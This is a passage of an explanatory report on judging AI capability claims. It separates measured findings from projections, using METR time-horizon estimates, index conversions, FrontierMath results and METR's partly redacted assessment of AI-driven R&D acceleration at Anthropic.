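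Similar evidence exists for a whole company, but it is harder to interpret. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Naam, METR judged that research with AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much was due to AI. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. A capability index also doesn't measure useful work, as Epoch's trial shows.

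A company can repeat Epoch's exercise on a small scale to see how well AI systems do its own work. Under30CEO suggests collecting five real tasks, giving each system the same messy files a new employee would get, and grading the results by the company's own standard. This will show what kinds of mistakes to expect, though five tasks are too few to measure reliability. The company should also record how long the checking takes.

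## Keeping present findings apart from projections

An assessment can mislead even if it quotes every number accurately, because measured numbers look the same as calculated or expected ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes an early case. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons measured the length of tasks that models could complete and extended the trend. Many readers took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most remote workers would arrive within five years. According to Second Thoughts, the paper showed little about when such AI would arrive, apart from giving evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

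### Three statements about task length

Suppose a briefing says that AI can do 12-hour software tasks, that the latest models manage 30 to 40 hours, and that tasks lasting weeks will follow in 2027. Only the 12-hour figure is a present finding. That figure is METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and although its interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, it is based on the model's attempts at tasks.

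The 30 to 40 hours is an inference from one measure to another. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated it from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Naam reports. Conversions like this depend on a relationship between index scores and horizons among models that METR has already tested. On the rule of thumb of five index points per doubling, a model d points above one with horizon h₀ has a horizon of

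h = h₀ × 2^(d/5)

METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. If the horizon doubles every five points, a model 15 points higher would have a horizon of 32 hours. That estimate falls to 23 hours if a doubling takes six points and rises to 54 hours if it takes four. The rule may also fail for models stronger than those used to derive it.

Todd's 35-hour figure, as Naam relays it, has no success rate, which matters even more. The possible readings differ widely if success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. If 35 hours is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is just over three hours. If it is the 80% horizon, the 50% horizon is more than nine working weeks.

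An earlier conversion shows how hard these estimates are to check. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in index score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings, which gave a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR's test of Mythos Preview established only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because the tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. That result is consistent with 87 hours but doesn't confirm it.

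Turning Todd's estimate into a finding would require giving a named model tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours and counting its successes. If the model succeeded on 20 of 40 such tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 35% to 65%. Timing one person on each task at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour would cost about $70,000. METR's November update partly meets this requirement because it includes tasks that take about a working week, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

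Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, projects that in 2027, if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. The 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every four months, it would reach two working weeks around January 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, it would get there around September 2027. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, even the faster trend wouldn't reach two weeks until June 2027. So "in 2027" is a reasonable reading of the trend, but the trend could break.

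The projection can't become a finding until someone tests a 2027 model on tasks that take people weeks. Until then, it can at least be stated specifically enough to be proved wrong, for instance as a prediction that an outside tester will measure a 50% horizon of at least 80 hours for a released model by the end of 2027.

Some readers need the projection more than the finding. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, and thinks it doesn't matter whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is sensible advice for someone writing a law that will take effect in two years. A manager deciding what to hand to an agent this month needs to know the current point and whether anyone measured it.

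### How quickly a finding ages

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

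The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. Suppose correct answers had been marked wrong on the same share of the original Tier 4 problems. A flawless model would then have scored only 58%, and the 5% score at launch would have been equivalent to about 9% on the sound problems. Under that pessimistic assumption, the corrections made a score so close to 100% possible but account for very little of the rise.

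A claim that AI cannot do something needs a date and a named system as much as a claim that it can. In the summer of 2025, a writer could have concluded from the launch score on the Tier 4 problems that AI cannot do research-level mathematics, and that claim would have been out of date within 14 months. The narrower claim that no model tested by July 2025 scored above about 5% on the original Tier 4 problems is still true.

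Claims that AI systems cannot do something usually become outdated sooner than claims that they can. Later models tend to keep the abilities of earlier ones, so a well-supported claim of ability normally remains true after the next release, though a company may retire the model or tighten its safeguards. A claim that no system can do a task becomes false as soon as one succeeds. This can happen without a new model, as when OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

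### Models that exist but are unreleased

A company's best model may not be available outside the company. This makes it harder to separate findings from projections, because the model already exists but readers cannot test claims about it.

Outsiders can sometimes check what an unreleased model produces. Anthropic's cryptography papers of 30 November were based on findings by an internal Claude model, and independent cryptographers could judge the attack without using the model. But they couldn't tell from the papers how many failed attempts came before it or how much help the model had. A benchmark score for an unreleased model is even harder to check because readers can examine only the number.

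The fullest outside account of unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October.

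METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of models and methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI scores, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
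| AECI, across alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would probably make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. thezvi thinks the internal results from unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, though someone looking only at public models could argue for this.

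METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering the informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic itself had warned in June that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

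METR lists as a finding that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This describes what METR saw in its data, but it is also partly a projection about those 12 months. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that it isn't confident in its current view.

### Why outsiders cannot check METR's estimate

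Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Outsiders cannot run the unreleased models, see most of the data or repeat the calculation with different assumptions. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

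Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, and Naam's call for more openness doesn't really address it, but readers still have to rely on METR's testimony because they can't see the evidence. That testimony is more credible than a company's claims about itself, since METR saw the data and reached conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

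A summary can also lose a lot of information. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was compatible with 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined something lower. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

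The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

An assessor can cite the November estimate by writing that METR, after seeing internal data that Anthropic has mostly withheld, thinks progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast. The estimate measures the pace of improvement, so it doesn't show that Model 4 can do any particular job.

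### What a higher score does not show

"Twice as fast" also assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal improvements. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence tests. Someone with an IQ of 130 probably reasons better than someone with an IQ of 115, but the test can't establish that the gap between them is as large as the gap between 115 and 100, because the scale's designers chose the spacing.

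The Epoch Capabilities Index spaces models by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two and three units above that score 73%, 88% and 95%. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore counts as much on the index as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the same results about as well and put the models in the same order, but with different gaps between them.

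The scale chosen for a capability index can create or remove an apparent acceleration. If a company's best model scores 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years, progress on that scale has doubled in speed. On another scale that preserves the order, the same models might score 100, 110 and 120, with no acceleration. Benchmark developers add to the problem because they write new tests to separate current models. If newer tests separate models more sharply than the index allows for, steady progress can appear to accelerate.

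Agreement between measures is useful evidence only if they don't share the same flaw. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, when reasoning models arrived. That makes a real acceleration more likely. But benchmark designers also moved towards mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning at about that time, and this shift could have produced the speed-up on several measures.

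Time horizons avoid part of this difficulty because hours are a real unit. A 12-hour task is four times as long as a three-hour task, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily four times as capable. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the nine hours gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later would be three times as large an advance as all AI progress up to GPT-5. Hardly anyone believes that, and METR's chart doesn't imply it.

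A writer can say that one model outscored another, solved 40 more problems, completed tasks that were twice as long, or did the work at half the cost. The scores don't support claims that it is twice as capable, that it has closed half the distance to human ability, or that AI in general is improving twice as fast. METR stays within these limits when it refers to well-specified tasks and names the index it used, but the unqualified headline that Anthropic's AI is improving twice as fast goes beyond them.

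### A form for recording a finding

The form below adds a human comparison and a review date to the parts of a testable claim. The example uses METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version | Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic |
| Date | When the result applied | First estimate after the model's release in November 2025 |
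| Access | Who can use this version | Publicly released model |
| Set-up | Harness, tools, attempts, rule on cheating | METR's harness, adjusted on separate tasks; normally six runs per task; cheating counts as failure |
| Task | What the system had to do | Mostly software, machine-learning and security tasks with checkable results |
| Rate with interval | Success rate and its uncertainty | 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes (95% interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes); 80% on tasks of 27 minutes |
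| Human comparison | Who did the same work, and how | Skilled professionals new to the project; time taken in successful attempts |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and any ties to the maker | METR, a non-profit that accepts access and free tokens from AI companies but no payment |
| Review date | When to check the entry again | After three months, or sooner if METR changes its tasks |

The Decoder reports that METR considered the interval's upper end, over 20 hours, likely to be noise from having few long tasks. Someone who quoted only that figure could present a five-hour finding as one of more than 20 hours.

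The review date would soon have been useful. METR revised the estimate to 320 minutes in January 2026. In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR now puts at about 12 hours. The original entry is still a correct record of METR's first estimate, but within three months of the original model's release, anyone using it to describe the best available system would have understated the horizon by a factor of about two and a half.

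Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours could not go into this form as a finding because it has no set-up or success rate, and no tester gave the model tasks of that length. It belongs in a separate list of estimates, alongside the index and the conversion rule.
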